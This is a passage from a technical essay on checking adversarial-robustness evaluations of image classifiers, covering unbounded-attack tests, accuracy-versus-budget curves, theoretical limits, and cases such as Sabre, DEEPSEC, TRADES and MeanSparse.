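| Stutz and colleagues | 10, 10 | 90%, 90% | not listed | not listed |

The unbounded attack failed at least twice on every model. Pintor and colleagues concluded that "all these evaluations are unreliable" and suggested adapting the attacks to each model. If they were right, better attacks should have reduced the models' robust accuracy well below the AutoPGD figures.

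For four of the six models, that hasn't happened. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks: two forms of AutoPGD, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. The AutoPGD figures for Carmon, Sehwag, Wu and Rebuffi come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of about five percentage points. Each is compatible with an AutoAttack figure for the full test set.

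The best-known column is a further check, because RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks and records the lowest accuracy reached. For some other defences, that accuracy is far below AutoAttack's figure. One fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluation added adversarial examples transferred from the network it was built on, and another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under AutoPGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack. For the four models here, the best-known figure is at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's, and those reductions come from the model designers' own evaluation. These models date from 2019 to 2021, so other researchers have had several years to break them. A better attack may still exist, but on present evidence the four failures were false alarms about the bounded result.

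AutoPGD overestimated the Ding model's robustness by almost nine points. On the whole CIFAR-10 test set, Croce and Hein measured 50.12% accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy and 50.26% with DLR, whereas AutoAttack reduced it to 41.44%. On the Carmon model, AutoPGD's overestimates were only 2.2 points with cross-entropy and 1.1 with DLR.

Most of the missing nine points came from the choice of direction. The DLR version had already used five random starts. When Croce and Hein aimed it at nine wrong classes, one at a time, accuracy fell to 41.74%. As in the one-pixel example, the attack had followed usable gradients towards the wrong place. The unbounded test is poorly suited to catching this kind of fault, and the Ding model had the fewest unbounded failures of the six. With ten images per model, a difference between two failures and four could easily be chance, but the count was no evidence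 that this evaluation was worse than the other four. The test correctly flagged the evaluation as faulty, but perhaps by luck.

### The model that failed on every input

The failure on the model of Stutz and colleagues was clearly a true alarm. They train a network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, until it gives every class about the same probability at the edge of the budget. The system rejects inputs on which the network's confidence is below a threshold, which they set so that at most 1% of correctly classified clean images are rejected.

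AutoPGD left this model with 90% accuracy, about the same as with no attack, since the model's error on clean CIFAR-10 images is 10.1%. The attack apparently had no effect, whether or not the perturbation was bounded.

Stutz and colleagues had already published much worse figures for their own model. They combined six attacks with a new one that maximises confidence in a wrong class. At a budget of 0.03, almost the same as 8/255, the error was 68.4% even with rejection. With rejection turned off, the confidence-maximising attack alone produced an error of 95.0%. With or without rejection, 90% robust accuracy was far too high. How rejections are counted can still matter a great deal. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.4. The method kept 75.50% robust accuracy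 when rejecting a changed image counted as a success, but for 99.30% of the test images it rejected at least one change no larger than 0.02.

The model is also hard to attack with the right loss. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the attack by Stutz and colleagues produced 5.0% error after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000. All seven attacks combined reached 39.1%. For a conventionally adversarially trained model, the error rose only from 46.2% after 200 steps to 49.9% after 1,000. An evaluator who used 200 steps by default would have concluded that the new model was much more robust than the conventional one.

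### Why sound evaluations failed the test

The four false alarms need an explanation, since an unbounded attack on an ordinary classifier ought to succeed. Across the five RobustBench models, the attack failed in 35 of 100 runs, which is surprisingly poor. Stutz and colleagues attacked five other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 0.06 and measured errors between 81% and 94%, so at most 19% of inputs were still classified correctly. The models differ, and several of those in the table are stronger, but an attack with no limit should still do better than one limited to 0.06. Gomes's unbounded PGD, described earlier, also reduced 24 of 25 models to zero accuracy.

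The most likely explanation is that the unbounded runs did not move the inputs far enough. The pseudocode of Pintor and colleagues keeps the original attack's number of steps and step size, and does not ensure that the attack can cross the pixel range.

Automatic step sizes can make this worse. Suppose an attack takes ten steps of 2/255 and then halves its step size after every ten steps. Its total reach is

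$$10 \cdot \frac{2}{255}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots\right) < \frac{40}{255} \approx 0.16,$$

however long it runs. Shrinking steps are useful for settling on the best point inside a small region, but here they would stop the attack well short of another class, and doubling the number of steps would hardly help.

One of the paper's controls supports this explanation. Pintor and colleagues also tested a conventional adversarially trained model with ordinary PGD, using 100 steps of 0.03, which together can cover three times the full pixel range. The attack had no failures in the unbounded test, and the model's 48% robust accuracy is close to the 49.25% on RobustBench. The comparison isn't controlled, because both the attack and the model changed. Repeating the six tests with large enough steps throughout could settle the matter.

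### What to conclude from each result

A pass rules out some gross faults. It shows that the attack can move the input, that its gradients are good enough to lead to some misclassification, and that the code detects a success when one occurs. This is useful to know before spending days on a larger evaluation. But a pass is almost no evidence that a particular robust accuracy is correct. The attack in the one-pixel example passed, yet it gave a robust accuracy of 100% when the true value was zero. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. An attack's success against an easier target is little evidence of that.

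A failure licenses a firm conclusion about the unbounded run and only a suspicion about the published figure. To turn the suspicion into a finding, the evaluator has to go back to the original budget:

1. Calculate the reach of the unbounded attack, allowing for any shrinking of the steps. If it can't cross the pixel range, lengthen the run and repeat the test.
2. If the attack still fails, look for one of the other causes and repair it.
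3. Run the repaired attack at the original budget, on the same images as before.

If robust accuracy drops substantially in the third step, the test failure reflected a real problem with the bounded evaluation. If it stays the same, the failure was probably a false alarm, though the repaired attack may have faults of its own. Passing after the first step doesn't show that the bounded evaluation is sound either, because the original attack may also have been too short for its own budget. Doubling the number of attack iterations is worthwhile there as well.

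A reader who can't rerun the attack can still learn something from how often it failed. If one failure in ten is enough to report a problem, all six models failed the test, so it didn't distinguish the four sound results from the two inflated ones. The only model with ten failures out of ten also had the most inflated accuracy. Failure on every input suggests that the attack isn't working at all, especially if the robust accuracy is close to the clean accuracy. A few failures are much harder to interpret without the step sizes.

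Pintor and colleagues set the thresholds of their other indicators cautiously because they consider a missed flaw far worse than a false alarm. That preference makes sense for researchers checking their own defence, since a false alarm leads to some extra computation, but it makes less sense for a critic who wants to dismiss someone else's result. Among these six models, a critic who relied on a few unbounded failures would have been wrong more often than right.

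## Accuracy against perturbation size, and claims that cannot be true

The unbounded test measures robust accuracy only at the largest possible budget. Measuring it at many budgets, from zero upwards, gives a curve, and a reader can sometimes spot a broken attack from the curve without running any code. Some published curves contain values that no model could achieve.

### Drawing and reading the curve

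An attack that looks for the smallest successful change produces the whole curve in one run. For each of n test images, the evaluator records the size d_i of the change the attack needed. An image that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero, and one on which the attack fails has an infinite distance. Measured robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images that needed more than ε:

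$$\hat{A}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : d_i > \varepsilon \,\}$$

Suppose a model misclassifies one of ten images without an attack, and an attack needs perturbations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.14 to make it misclassify the other nine. Accuracy starts at 90%. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attack succeeds on four of the nine, so robust accuracy is 50%. It reaches zero at 0.14.

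PGD works at a fixed budget, so computing the curve directly takes one run for every point. Carlini and colleagues instead recommend the per-image binary search described earlier, which takes eight runs per image rather than 256 at a resolution of 1/256. The evaluator can then use the budget it finds for each image as the distance d_i.

The methods that need less compute can hide a faulty attack. An accuracy curve built from distances can never rise, because an image that counts as broken at one budget also counts as broken at every larger one. Separate PGD runs can produce a rising curve, which is a sign that the attack is faulty. An evaluator who uses binary search should therefore also run PGD separately at a few budgets.

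The curve should start at the model's clean accuracy, never rise, fall to the level of random guessing and eventually reach zero. For a balanced test set under ℓ∞, accuracy should fall to random guessing by a budget of 0.5, according to the grey-image argument, and to zero by a budget of 1, according to the full-range argument. Most models should reach both levels at much smaller budgets. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read MNIST digits under noise of 0.3, but that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. They ask evaluators to extend the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every image.

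A long flat stretch well above chance is suspicious. The attack may be unable to move far enough to use the larger budgets. PGD started from the original image can move at most N × α, the number of steps times the step size, so it behaves the same at every larger budget and the curve is flat from there on. If the plateau begins at that budget, the likely cause is too few steps or too small a step size. If it begins much earlier, masked gradients are a better guess.

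Some plateaus are real, though. If a model turns every pixel black or white, with a cut-off at 0.5, before classifying the image, and the test images are already pure black and white, then no change smaller than 0.5 has any effect and the true curve is flat up to that point. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so a plateau on MNIST is weaker evidence of a fault than one on colour photographs.

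### Why accuracy should not rise

Write S_ε for the set of changes allowed at budget ε, and take a larger budget ε′. Every change in S_ε is also in S_ε′. If the model is right about an image under every change in S_ε′, it is therefore right under every change in S_ε. The images that are robust at the larger budget are a subset of those that are robust at the smaller one, so true robust accuracy A satisfies

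$$A(\varepsilon') \le A(\varepsilon) \quad \text{whenever } \varepsilon \le \varepsilon'.$$

An ideal attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, so its measured accuracy curve is the true curve and can't rise as ε grows. In particular, accuracy under attack can't be higher than clean accuracy, which is the value at ε = 0, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

Real attacks can break this rule because they don't search the whole allowed region. Suppose a model misclassifies a one-pixel image only when the change is between +0.02 and +0.04. A single-step attack that raises the pixel by its whole budget succeeds at a budget of 0.03, but at 0.06 it moves past the adversarial examples and fails. PGD is less prone to this because it takes several steps, but many implementations set the step size as a fraction of the budget, so a larger budget can still make it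 jump over a narrow region.

An evaluator can correct the curve by carrying successes forward, since an adversarial example found at 0.03 is also valid at 0.06. This brings the estimate closer to the truth but hides rises in accuracy, so it's best to look at the raw results first. Rises of a few tenths of a percentage point may be due to random starting points. A rise of several percentage points on the same images means that the attack at the larger budget is missing adversarial examples that were found at the smaller one.

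Before blaming the attack, a reader should check that every point on the curve was measured on the same model and the same images. Some papers plot a separately trained model for each budget, and the proof doesn't apply to those curves. Others attack only the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. If clean accuracy is 80% and the model withstands the attack on 90% of those images, the paper may print 80% and 90% side by side, but robust accuracy on the full test set is 72%.

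### The midpoint limit

The grey-image argument says nothing about budgets below 0.5. Pairs of similar images give limits at smaller budgets. Let x and x′ be two images of different classes, and let D be their ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference between corresponding pixel values. Their midpoint m is the image whose pixel values are the averages of theirs, so

$$|x_i - m_i| = |x'_i - m_i| = \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{2} \le \frac{D}{2} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

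The midpoint m is a valid image because each of its values lies between two valid values. At any budget of D/2 or more, an attacker can turn either image into m. A deterministic model gives m a single label, which can be right for at most one of the two images, so no such model is robust on both. The same argument works under ℓ2, with D as the Euclidean distance.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this into a limit on accuracy over a whole dataset. Each pair of images within 2ε of each other forces at least one error at budget ε. If a dataset of n images contains k such pairs with no image in common, robust accuracy is at most 1 − k/n. The pairs must not overlap, because if one cat image is close to fifty dog images, a model can get the cat wrong and all fifty dogs right. For two classes, the largest possible set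 of separate pairs gives the exact limit, which some classifier achieves.

With more than two classes, the limit depends on whether the model is deterministic. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) consider three images from three classes in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*. An attacker can turn any two of them into the same image, but can't do this with all three at once. A deterministic model can be robust on only one of the three. A model that chooses at random between the two possible labels can be right half the time on each image, so its expected accuracy is 50% rather than 33%. The limit for deterministic models can therefore be too low for a randomised defence.

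### What the limit rules out in practice

Using the limit requires knowing how far apart the classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distance they found in each dataset and half that distance, where the midpoint limit begins. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

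| Dataset | Typical budget | Smallest distance between classes | Midpoint limit begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three bad examples, including a duplicate image with two different labels. The distances from test images to training images are slightly larger, at 0.812 for MNIST and 0.220 for CIFAR-10.

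On CIFAR-10, the limit applies only above a budget of 0.106, which is more than three times the usual budget. It is weak even there, because 0.106 is half the distance between the closest pair among tens of thousands of images. Just above that budget, the limit rules out only a perfect score on the training set. Robust accuracy on a test set depends on distances between pairs of test images, which the published figures do not include.

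Below these thresholds, the data don't limit robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues proved this with a classifier that gives an image the label of the nearest class. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier labels it correctly. This isn't a practical defence, because the classifier has to know in advance where all the images of each class are. But it shows that 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is mathematically possible, though implausible.

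Bhagoji and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting pairs among 2,000 images from each of two classes. Under ℓ∞, the smallest possible error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where it jumped to 50%. This bound can therefore catch only greatly exaggerated robustness claims, and they called it "not very informative" for judging a robust classifier.

Under ℓ2, the data can give a tighter limit than the pixel range does. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the general ℓ2 guarantees begin at budgets of 14, which is enough to turn any image solid grey, and 28, which is enough to turn it into any other image. Carlini and colleagues report that the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An attacker could submit that other image, and a model with high clean accuracy will nearly always give it the different label. If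 a paper reports that its attack needed a median ℓ2 change of 12 on MNIST, the attack is missing much closer adversarial examples. The midpoint between the two images is closer still, at under 4.5 for half of the digits, so the true ceiling on the median is probably well below 9, by an amount that depends on how many separate pairs there are.

### Sabre

Expert reviewers sometimes miss impossible values. Diallo and Patras (2024), in *Sabre*, proposed a defence that filters an input's frequencies to remove adversarial noise and then reconstructs the input. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2024. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out two faults visible in the published results.

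One curve of accuracy against perturbation budget on MNIST showed accuracy above 60% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The true figure can't be much more than 10%, because that budget lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey.

The other objection was that Sabre seemed to do better under attack. One row of results showed 83% accuracy on clean inputs and 94% on attacked ones. Diallo and Patras replied that the defence removes noise from the inputs, which improves accuracy. Carlini answered that an attack that does nothing would then be stronger than the attacks in the paper. This seems right, provided that both figures describe the same model and the same inputs. Denoising might explain why the attacked inputs were easier to classify, but 94% can't be the worst-case accuracy when unchanged inputs give 83%. The objection based on the 10% ceiling at a budget of 0.5 is stronger because it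 doesn't depend on any such condition.

These faults showed that the attack was broken but not why. The cause was a single line in the evaluation code, which wrapped Sabre's input transformation in a function called BPDAWrapper. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding, computes gradients from an approximation and helps when the real ones are useless. Sabre's transformation had gradients that an attack could use, but the wrapper discarded them. Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that removing the wrapper, with the rest of the line unchanged, reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

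Carlini's account is the main source for what happened next. Diallo and Patras told him their first code release had been incomplete, and published a new version with a component that the conference paper had not described. They said the omitted details weren't fundamental to the method and that space had been short. Carlini objected that a component needed to stop the attack can't be inessential.

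The new component rounds pixel values using a formula that depends on a setting named eps, presumably the perturbation budget. With eps at 0.3, a common budget for MNIST, it rounds every value to 0 or 1, and with eps at 0.031 it rounds to the nearest tenth. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradients are of little use to an attack, and this time BPDA was appropriate. The new evaluation did not apply BPDA to the rounding step. Carlini did, again by changing one line, and broke the defence a second time.

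Diallo and Patras then said that the code needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini writes that he emailed them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but never got a description of the change. He published his criticism on 6 May 2024. Later that month they sent him new code with about 300 lines of changes, and he broke that version by commenting out one line.

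Each repair left the attack with another fault. But a reviewer could see that the evaluation was wrong by looking up the accuracy at 0.5 and comparing the clean and attacked figures, without finding any of the faulty lines or even understanding how Sabre works.

Carlini describes a similar case from the same conference a year earlier. That paper's curve showed attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time at an ℓ∞ budget of 2.5, on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Any budget above 1 is equivalent to 1, where a working attack always succeeds. The paper also reported robustness to an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image. Almost every MNIST digit lies within that area, so the attacker could erase the digit and draw a different one. The reasoning behind the midpoint limit applies to this second claim too, although it doesn't involve a norm. If the threat model lets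 an attacker turn images of two different classes into the same image, a model can't reliably classify both correctly.

A reader should check the units on the horizontal axis before calling a value impossible. Some papers measure budgets on a scale from 0 to 255, and others standardise the pixel values first, so a budget above 1 can be legitimate.

### Smooth curves that are too high

A curve can have the right shape and still greatly overstate robustness. Suppose an attack always finds an adversarial example, but one that is three times as far away as the nearest. The measured curve is then the true curve stretched sideways:

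$$\hat{A}(\varepsilon) = A(\varepsilon / 3)$$

The curve starts at clean accuracy, never rises and eventually reaches zero. In the ten-image example above, the attack measured 50% robust accuracy at 0.031. If every distance it found was three times the true distance, the true distances for the last two images are 0.033 and 0.047 and all the others are below 0.031, so true robust accuracy is 20%. The curve contains no sign of this error.

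The limits from the data don't help at ordinary budgets either, because they are so far above what real models achieve that a paper could understate its model's error by tens of percentage points without contradicting them. Dai and colleagues compared the best possible ℓ2 error on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images with the error of the best certified models they could find. On MNIST, those models had errors of 27% at a budget of 1.52 and 44% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the errors were 60% at a budget of 1.0 and 80% at 2.0. The best possible error was zero in all four cases. Certified figures are pessimistic, since they count an image as an error whenever the proof fails, but Dai and colleagues also found a large gap for adversarially trained models under a strong attack. On a three-class version of CIFAR-10, such a model's error didn't fall much below 60% at a budget where the best possible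 error was close to zero.

The check also depends on how much of the curve a paper shows. The midpoint limit for MNIST applies only from a perturbation size of about 0.37. If Diallo and Patras had ended their MNIST curve at 0.3, it could not have contained an impossible value, even though the attack would have been just as broken.

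## Comparing attacks whose order of strength is known

When a paper reports several attacks on one model, a reader can often tell in advance which should do better. The best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack, because an attacker who sees a model's gradients can ignore them. Similarly, an attacker allowed a hundred gradient steps can do anything that an attacker limited to one step can do. If the attack that should be weaker does better, something is wrong with the attack that should be stronger.

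Unlike a failed unbounded test, a reversal here is direct evidence about the published robust accuracy, because both attacks use the stated perturbation budget. If a white-box attack reduces accuracy to 80% and a black-box attack reduces it to 67%, true robust accuracy is at most 67%, whatever went wrong with the white-box attack. It is probably lower, because a repaired white-box attack should find more adversarial examples.

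The guarantee applies to the best possible attack of each kind, not to every pair of actual attacks. PGD doesn't contain a black-box search as a special case, so even in a sound evaluation it can fail on a few images where the black-box search succeeds. A fair comparison also uses the same model, images and perturbation budget for both attacks, and gives the supposedly stronger one enough computation. Black-box attacks often make thousands of queries per image, and ten-step PGD may do slightly worse than one of them just because it stopped early.

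### Why averages can hide a reversal

Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on images 1 to 6 out of ten, and a black-box attack succeeds on images 4, 5, 7 and 8. The white-box attack leaves 40% accuracy and the black-box attack leaves 60%, which is the expected order. But the white-box attack missed adversarial examples for images 7 and 8, so true robust accuracy is at most 20%. Evaluators therefore have to compare the attacks image by image.

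Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting results the same way, by taking the best attack for each image and then averaging. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a}\; c(a,x) \;\le\; \min_{a}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; c(a,x).$$

In the example, the left side is 20% and the right side is 40%. Both are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the left one is tighter.

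Averaging over the attacks as well is much worse. If three attacks leave 95%, 90% and 10% accuracy, their average is 65%, but the model's robust accuracy is at most 10% because the third attack reduces it that far. Carlini (2019) describes this error in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences that appeared at a leading security conference that year, scored each defence by an average over attacks instead of by the most effective one. Its attack code also contained mistakes that made attacks look much weaker than they were, which raised the averages.

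Carlini also objects that DEEPSEC generated its adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested them on the defences. This is a legitimate weak attack, but DEEPSEC did not also attack each defence directly, so there was no stronger result to compare it with.

### One step against many

The usual single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which spends the whole budget at once:

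$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

PGD normally does much better than FGSM. Athalye and colleagues write that if FGSM does better, PGD has probably got stuck at a local optimum. For example, the loss on a one-pixel image might rise until the pixel has changed by 0.01, fall for a while, and then rise again to an adversarial example at 0.03. With a budget of 0.03, FGSM jumps to the adversarial example in one step, while PGD with steps of 0.002 climbs to the first peak and then moves back and forth across it.

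*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports such a reversal on ResNet-20, an ordinary image network. With a budget of 255/255, FGSM reduced one ResNet-20 model to 0% accuracy, while none of the three iterative attacks did so when they used the cross-entropy loss. An iterative attack with momentum left another model with 16% accuracy. The researchers treated the result as a fault in the iterative attacks and worked on improving one of them, AutoPGD, rather than adopting FGSM as their main attack.

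A reversal at such a large budget is weak evidence about smaller ones. A single step of that size turns every pixel with a nonzero gradient fully black or fully white, and a model may well misclassify the resulting pattern even if the gradient gave no useful direction for an attack. The comparison is more informative at the budget for which the paper claims robustness.

Some evaluations use only one attack, so there is nothing to compare. According to Athalye and colleagues, the original evaluation of the defence that randomly switches off neurons used only a single-step gradient attack. Their own iterative attack reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

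### Gradients against queries

Black-box attacks can replace the gradient in two main ways. Some estimate it by finite differences. They change a pixel or a block of pixels slightly, observe how the loss changes, and use the estimates in PGD. Others use a guided random search. Square Attack, for example, changes random square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help, and gradually shrinks the squares. Neither method is affected by missing or misleading gradients.

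On a sound model, both should do worse than gradient attacks. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, attacked three conventional adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The models' accuracies were 53%, 62% and 65% under finite-difference PGD, and 42%, 53% and 52% under ordinary PGD.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained two models with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Both models were trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, using the same settings but different random seeds. Ten-step PGD left 24.4% accuracy on the first model and 28.7% on the second, so the second looked more robust. But Square Attack left 24.3% on the first and only 12.2% on the second.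 The full AutoAttack suite, which includes Square Attack, left 20.3% and 10.4%.

Anyone who chose between these models by PGD accuracy would have picked the one with half the robustness of the other. Using only ten PGD steps does not fully explain the wrong ranking, because each of AutoAttack's three gradient attacks still left the second model with about 19% accuracy. The tiny reversal on the first model, 24.4% against 24.3%, probably does come from the short PGD run.

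Li and colleagues then used the comparison to detect unstable training runs, which they defined as those where PGD accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. Seven of ten runs were unstable at their default settings, and none of ten were when they doubled the weight on the robustness penalty. This is a good reason to repeat the check on every trained model, since a model trained with one seed can pass when a model trained with another fails.

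Researchers also use the normal order as evidence for a defence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its defence does not rely on gradient masking, partly on the ground that accuracy was higher under Square Attack than under AutoAttack's other three components. That rules out the large reversal found in the TRADES runs, but a defence can preserve the order of the average accuracies and still cause every attack in the comparison to miss adversarial examples.

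### Direct attacks against transferred examples

Adversarial examples made for one model often work against another. An evaluator can therefore attack a similar model, called the source, and test the resulting examples on the defended model without using the defended model's gradients. A direct attack on the defended model should succeed more often than these transferred examples.

Thermometer encoding, which turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros, failed this comparison in its designers' own evaluation. Their direct attack left the model with 80% accuracy, but examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model left it with 67%. Readers of the original paper could have concluded that the 80% figure was at least 13 points too high and that the direct attack was faulty.

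Athalye and colleagues repaired the attack with the smooth ramp described earlier. In a ten-level code, digit k jumps from 0 to 1 when the pixel value x passes k/10, and the ramp for that digit is

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\left(\max\left(x - k/10,\; 0\right),\; 1\right)$$

At x = 0.66, the ramps for the first six digits, which are switched on, have a slope of 1, and the ramps for the other four have a slope of 0. The true code has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but the ramps give the attack a usable gradient through those six digits. With this gradient, the attack reduced accuracy to 30%. The reversal had exposed only 13 points of a 50-point overestimate, so the size of a reversal does not reliably indicate the size of the error.

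Athalye and colleagues also attacked a version without adversarial training. Its accuracy was 50% under the designers' attack, but the repaired attack reduced it to 1% at half the perturbation budget and 0% at the full budget. The encoding alone gave no measurable protection. They think the adversarially trained version was less robust than a model with ordinary adversarial training because it had trained against the weak attack.

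Transferred examples are usually so weak that even a badly broken direct attack can beat them. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested transfer attacks on four strong defended models, where they succeeded on roughly 0.4% to 1.1% of inputs, compared with 26% to 28% for AutoAttack. A white-box attack that found only a tenth of AutoAttack's adversarial examples would still have succeeded more often than the transfer attacks.

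The choice of source model matters a lot. *RobustBlack* found that a defence combining a robust network with a standard one did relatively badly against black-box attacks, and attributed this to source models that resemble the standard network. If a defence adds a component to an existing network, that network is the obvious source to try first.

### Gradient search against random sampling

The crudest attack draws random points from the allowed region and checks whether the model misclassifies any of them. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 samples or more per image, and say random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples where a gradient attack has failed.

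Let p be the share of the allowed region that is adversarial. The chance that at least one of n independent samples is adversarial is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n .$$

With p = 0.00001 and n = 100,000, this is about 63%. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300,000 samples.

For real images, p is often far smaller than that, because random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out. Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a model whose score for the correct class depends linearly and equally on all of them. The best attack moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, for a total effect of 3,072ε. If each change is instead uniformly random between −ε and ε, the total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

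$$\varepsilon\sqrt{3072/3} = 32\,\varepsilon .$$

Suppose a total of 307ε is enough to make the model misclassify the image. A gradient attack can reach that total with a tenth of its budget. A random sample reaches it only by landing 9.6 standard deviations above average, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²², so 100,000 random samples will almost certainly all fail.

In this example, p reaches 0.00001 only if the best attack on the image needs no more than 4.4% of the budget. With a budget of 8/255, that is about a third of one brightness level. Moving every value by exactly ε, up or down at random, raises p, but reaching 0.00001 still requires an image that the best attack can break with less than about 8% of the budget. Real models aren't linear and depend on some pixels more than others, which changes these numbers but doesn't remove the basic problem.

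If random sampling succeeds where the gradient attack failed, that is strong evidence against the gradient attack, which missed an image it should have broken easily. A failure by random sampling provides almost no evidence. This test differs from Square Attack, which builds on its earlier successes. *Square Attack*, the paper that introduced that method, distinguishes iterative guided search from sampling inside the allowed region.

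### A differentiable front end that masks gradients

Defences that mask gradients often have an obvious likely cause, such as rounding or randomness. Boytsov and colleagues produced severe masking without one. They placed a denoising network in front of an existing classifier, froze the classifier, and adversarially trained only the front end, with a tiny learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds the input image to the output of the network's layers and normally helps gradients to flow.

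Because the front end hardly changes its input, Boytsov and colleagues could correct the attack by computing gradients from the classifier alone and testing the resulting images on the complete model. The table gives the accuracy left by each attack (ViT is a vision transformer). The tests used 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNet, so several figures are uncertain by five points or more.

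| Classifier behind the front end | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 23% | 0% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 62% | 0% |

PGD used 50 steps and five random starts, so its failure isn't explained by too few steps or restarts. Square Attack exposed the problem in every row. The last row shows the risk of relying on a single black-box attack, because finite-difference PGD left the model with higher accuracy than AutoAttack's gradient attacks did. An evaluator who compared only those two results would have seen the normal order on a model with no robustness.

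### The warnings in AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack automates an image-by-image comparison between gradient and black-box attacks. It runs its three gradient attacks first, then runs the black-box Square Attack only on the images where all three failed. If Square Attack succeeds on any of these images, it has found an adversarial example that the gradient attacks missed.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) added a warning to its leaderboard that marks an evaluation as potentially unreliable when Square Attack reduces robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images out of 10,000. The idea came from a defence called k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack reduced accuracy by over ten points more than the gradient attacks did. The designers of this defence, mentioned earlier, had reported an accuracy of 52.4%, which fell to 7.40% after thirty restarts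 of Square Attack.

AutoAttack gives separate warnings for models it was not designed for: those with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop that runs during classification. Ecosyste.ms' *fra31/auto-attack*, a catalogue copy of the software's documentation, dates the automatic checks to September 2021. Ecosyste.ms' record from September 2025 lists the last code change as May 2024, so the checks have probably changed little since.

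The leaderboard flag misses some errors. A defence called MeanSparse adds an operation to an already robust network, and RobustBench did not flag it in April 2026. But AutoPGD did better once it used an approximate gradient for the added operation. These are the results for three networks, the last of them from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard:

| Dataset and network | Original network, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, corrected attack |
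|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seemed to add between one and about two points of robustness, but under the corrected attack each gain became a small loss. The overestimates are only two to three points, enough to reverse the conclusion about whether the method helps. The leaderboard lists the reliability of many older entries as unknown.

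Pintor and colleagues gave a reason to expect such misses. Finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation, so Square Attack can fail where a good gradient attack would succeed. They prefer to check the gradient attack's own run for faults, which takes much less computation.

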